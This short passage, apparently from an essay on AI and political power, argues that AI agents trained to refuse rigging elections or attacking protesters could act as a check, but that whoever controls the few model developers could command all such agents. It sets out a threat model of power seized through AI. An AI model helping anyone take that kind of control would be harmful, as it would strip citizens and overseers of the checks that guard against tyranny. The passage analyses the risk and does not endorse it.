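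AI agents could also provide some of the restraint that human staff provide now. Developers could train them to refuse to rig an election or attack peaceful protesters, and design AI organisations so that a refusal stops the work. Such refusals might be more reliable than human conscience, given how many officials and soldiers have carried out atrocities. But a tyrant today has to win over or frighten thousands of separate people. If the officials and soldiers were instances of a few models, he would only need to control the companies that train them.
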